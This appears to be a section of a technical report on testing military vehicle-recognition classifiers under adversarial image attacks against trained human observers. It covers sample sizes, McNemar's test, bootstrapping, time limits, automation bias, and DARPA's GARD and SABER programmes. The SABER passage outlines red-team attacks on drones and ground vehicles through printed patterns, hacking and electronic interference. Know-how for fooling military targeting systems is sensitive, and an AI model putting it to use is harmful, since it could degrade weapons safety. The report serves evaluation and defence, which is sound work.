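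On difficult images, the panel's majority answer can change by chance. Suppose the panel fails to recognise 7% of the vehicles under the attack on the robust classifier and 3% under noise. About four percentage points of the loss under attack then come from how the attack arranges its changes to the image, and the other three come from poorer image quality and chance.

The panel must label every scene, including those the classifiers named correctly, because a classifier may still output a label that no longer fits. The testers decide on the majority rule before they see any scores, and publish the curves with and without the invalid images.

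### How many images are enough

If a recogniser names a share *p* of *n* unrelated images correctly, the 95% interval around its accuracy is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

At 80% accuracy on 400 images, the 95% confidence interval is 3.9 percentage points either way. For a single vehicle type, with about 67 images, it is nearly ten points.

Frames from one clip are not unrelated. They share the vehicle, the weather and the ground, so a recogniser that gets one of them right will probably get the next one right too. With *m* frames per clip and a correlation of ρ between the results on any two of them, the effective number of images is

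*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Twenty frames per clip and a correlation of 0.5 give 400 / 10.5, or about 38.

| Source of the images | Effective number | 95% interval at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 clips, 1 frame each | 400 | ± 4 points |
| 100 clips, 4 frames each | 160 | ± 6 points |
| 20 clips, 20 frames each | 38 | ± 13 points |
| 20 clips, 1,000 frames each | 40 | ± 12 points |

The last row has 50 times as many images as the row above it but provides almost no more information, so the constructed test takes one image from each pass. Large frame counts in published tests are suspect for the same reason. Liezenga and colleagues used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, which at the same correlation would provide about as much information as 156 unrelated frames.

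The human side of the test has 800 answers for each version. If an attack truly lowers people's accuracy by five percentage points, the difference will be statistically significant about 70% of the time. A true loss of two points would be significant only about one time in six. Testers who find no significant loss should therefore publish the confidence interval rather than claim that the attack had no effect on people. If the measured loss were one point, for example, the interval would run from a gain of about three points to a loss of about five.

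### Comparing answers image by image

People and classifiers label the same images, so testers can compare their answers for each image. The next table covers the attack on the robust classifier at four levels and uses one of the two human answers for each image.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 260 | 60 |
| Person wrong | 30 | 50 |

The person is right on 320 images (80%) and the classifier on 290 (72.5%). The 310 images on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to decide which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 90. If the two were equally accurate, those 90 should divide about evenly, and the test measures how far they depart from that:

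(|60 − 30| − 1)² / (60 + 30) = 841 / 90 ≈ 9.3

If the recognisers were equally accurate, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and reach 9.3 about 0.2% of the time. Luck would therefore be an unlikely explanation for the person's 7.5-point lead, which has a 95% interval of about 3 to 12 points.

Those figures are valid only if the 400 images are unrelated. Suppose instead that they came from 20 clips of 20 frames each. Suppose also that the 60 images only the person got right were all the frames of three clips, and the 30 only the classifier got right were one whole clip and half of another. The person then did better on three clips and the classifier on two. Five coin tosses always give at least three of one side, so this split is no evidence that either is better, although McNemar's test on the individual images still gives a statistic of 9.3.

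### Resampling clips and observers

The observers, like the images, are a sample. If skill varies between observers with a standard deviation of ten points, the average for 20 people is uncertain by more than four points either way, however many images they see. With five people, it is uncertain by about nine points or more.

The bootstrap handles both kinds of uncertainty. A computer draws 20 observers at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws clips in the same way, keeping all the frames of a clip together. It then recalculates the curves, weighting each human answer by the number of times its observer was drawn multiplied by the number of times its clip was drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an interval for every point on the curves and for the gap between them.

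Each sample must use the same clips for people and classifiers, or the comparison loses the benefit of pairing. If several clips show the same physical tank, testers should sample vehicles instead of clips.

Redrawing observers matters most for the radar images. Twenty analysts are hard to recruit, and a team that can find only ten would do better to drop the 2-level budgets, which have little effect on people, than to add scenes.

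Testers who want to draw conclusions about adversarial training in general need to test several networks of each kind, because two networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights can differ in accuracy. A buyer who wants to know about one finished product can test that product alone.

### Realistic time limits

Giving an observer ten seconds may allow more time than a soldier gets. Witnesses discussed military AI and human control over life-and-death decisions at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held in the US Congress on 16 September. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

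Commanders describe the same speed as an advantage. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that people would always make the final decision to shoot, but that AI could reduce hours or even days of work to seconds. They also describe a US Army corps that used the Maven system to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If every target still needed the same human work, the 20 would have a hundredth of the time for each one. Software now does much of that work, so the real reduction is presumably smaller, but nobody can assume that a reviewer has ten seconds to study each picture.

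The testers therefore repeat the experiment with 20 new observers and a three-second limit. If the human accuracy curve starts lower but keeps its shape, haste makes people less accurate but no more vulnerable to the attack. If the curve falls more steeply as the attack budget grows, hurried people are also easier to mislead. The photograph experiments don't show which outcome to expect.

The time limit should reflect the job. Testers could time gunners or analysts at work and base limits on, for example, the median and the fastest tenth of their decision times. They should record response times in any case. Ratches lists time as one of three basic measures of target-recognition software, along with the ROC curve and the confusion matrix. A person who keeps the same accuracy under attack but takes twice as long is still performing worse.

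### Showing people the machine's answer

In practice, many soldiers will see an image with the software's label already on it. Their accuracy then depends on when they accept the label, because they can trust the software so much that they approve its mistakes or so little that they get no benefit from it.

A further 20 observers therefore see each thermal image together with the robust classifier's answer. Suppose that whenever they would have disagreed with it, they accept its answer 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In the paired table for attacked images, only the person is right on 60 images and only the classifier on 30, so the observers lose 70% of the 60 and gain 70% of the 30. On clean images, suppose only the person is right on 30 and only the classifier on 54.

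| | Person alone | Classifier alone | Person who sees the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80% | 86% | 84% |
| Attacked images, 4 levels | 80% | 72.5% | 75% |

The same habit of accepting the classifier's advice raises observers' scores by four points without an attack and lowers them by five under one. To benefit from the advice on attacked images, observers would have to be more than twice as likely to accept it when only the classifier is right as when only they are right. They could do that only if they could tell from the image or the display when to doubt the advice.

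This part of the experiment needs a smaller share of attacked images than the main test, where eight of the ten versions are attacked and observers would soon learn to ignore the classifier. Here only 40 of each person's 400 images are attacked, all at 4 levels, so twenty observers still supply 800 answers on attacked images. Testers must score these answers separately, because the average score over the whole session, about 83%, would make the classifier's advice look purely helpful.

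Another 40 images are clean but carry the label that the classifier gave to the attacked version. They separate the effect of a wrong label from the effect of altered pixels. If people do as badly on these images as on the attacked ones, the attack misled them through the label. Training them better to recognise when to distrust the software might then help more than a better screen.

The observers answer once, with the label in view from the start. If they named the vehicle before seeing the label, the testers could count changed answers directly, but people may be less willing to change an answer they have already given.

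### Guidance from NIST and the Pentagon

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, provides a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Testers can use these categories to state a threat model that others will understand. The taxonomy is meant to inform later standards and practice guides. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe an experiment, with or without people.

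The Pentagon's rules are closer to a test plan. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, meaning tests under conditions close to real use. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports testing during development. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it.

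The department's web page on the subject describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging. A buyer who wants to know whether software outperforms the crews it would assist should therefore specify the human baseline in the test plan, including the number of observers, their training and their time limit.

### DARPA's GARD programme

DARPA designed GARD in 2019 as four years of basic research on defences. Military systems and military datasets were out of scope. Its two main measures compare software with software:

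defence figure of merit = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

improvement over baseline defence = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

*N* is an undefended system's accuracy without an attack, and *P* is its accuracy under attack. *M* is the accuracy under attack with the new defence, and *B* is the accuracy under attack with a standard defence, such as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. In the constructed test at 8 levels, the ordinary classifier gives *N* = 93 and *P* = 1, and the robust one gives *M* = 60. The figure of merit is 59/92, or 0.64, which would have met GARD's first-phase goal of 0.3 for images but not its second-phase goal of 0.7. The calculation does not use the human score of 76% on the same images.

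The final-phase goals for images were 0.95 on the first measure and 3 on the second. No defence can score 3 on the second measure where the standard defence already works fairly well. On CIFAR-10, for example, attacks cut an undefended network's accuracy from 95% to roughly zero, but the standard defence keeps it at about 46%, so even a perfect defence would score only about 2. GARD planned to use larger and harder image sets, where the goal may have been reachable, but the example shows how much the ratio depends on the standard defence's accuracy.

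DARPA asked teams to show how both measures varied across random samples of inputs, but the rule that targets "must be in the 90th percentile" is ambiguous. It could mean that nine samples in ten had to reach the target, or only the best one in ten.

GARD's most useful legacy for a tester is free software. DARPA's *GARD* page lists Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a set of tools for evaluating and defending models. It also lists APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that fool detectors. According to DefenseScoop (2024), some of GARD's tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office as the programme wound down. The software could produce the attacked images for a test with people, but the tester would still need to find trained observers.

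### DARPA's SABER programme

SABER, DARPA's successor to GARD, attacks working military machines in the field. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the programme is needed because researchers have tested attacks mostly under well-controlled conditions, so the risk to AI systems on a battlefield remains largely unknown.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes two planned nine-month exercises. In one, a team of attackers tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, the team tries to make drones with visible-light and thermal cameras fail in missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The attackers may use printed patterns, hacking or electronic interference, but they receive no passwords or model weights in advance. This threat is much more realistic than a PGD attack with full access to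 the model, and the exercises can reveal weaknesses that no set of stored images would expose.

SABER scores the attackers with

1 / (θ_P *P* + θ_T *T* + θ_C *C*)

Here *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights. If each weight is one third, *P* is 0.7, *T* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.3, the score is 2. If the attackers then halve the time and the cost, the score rises by 36% to about 2.7, although the attack does no more damage. That makes sense for judging attackers, who have limited time and money, but the score can rise without the vehicle becoming easier to fool.

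The exercises are probably still under way. In May 2026, the software company Kitware announced a two-year SABER contract that includes field tests (Kitware, 2026). The performance measure compares each machine under attack with the same machine before the attack, so it does not need a human driver or observer. DARPA could add a human comparison at modest cost by showing trained people the recorded camera images from the same runs, with and without the attackers' patterns in view, and asking them what they see.
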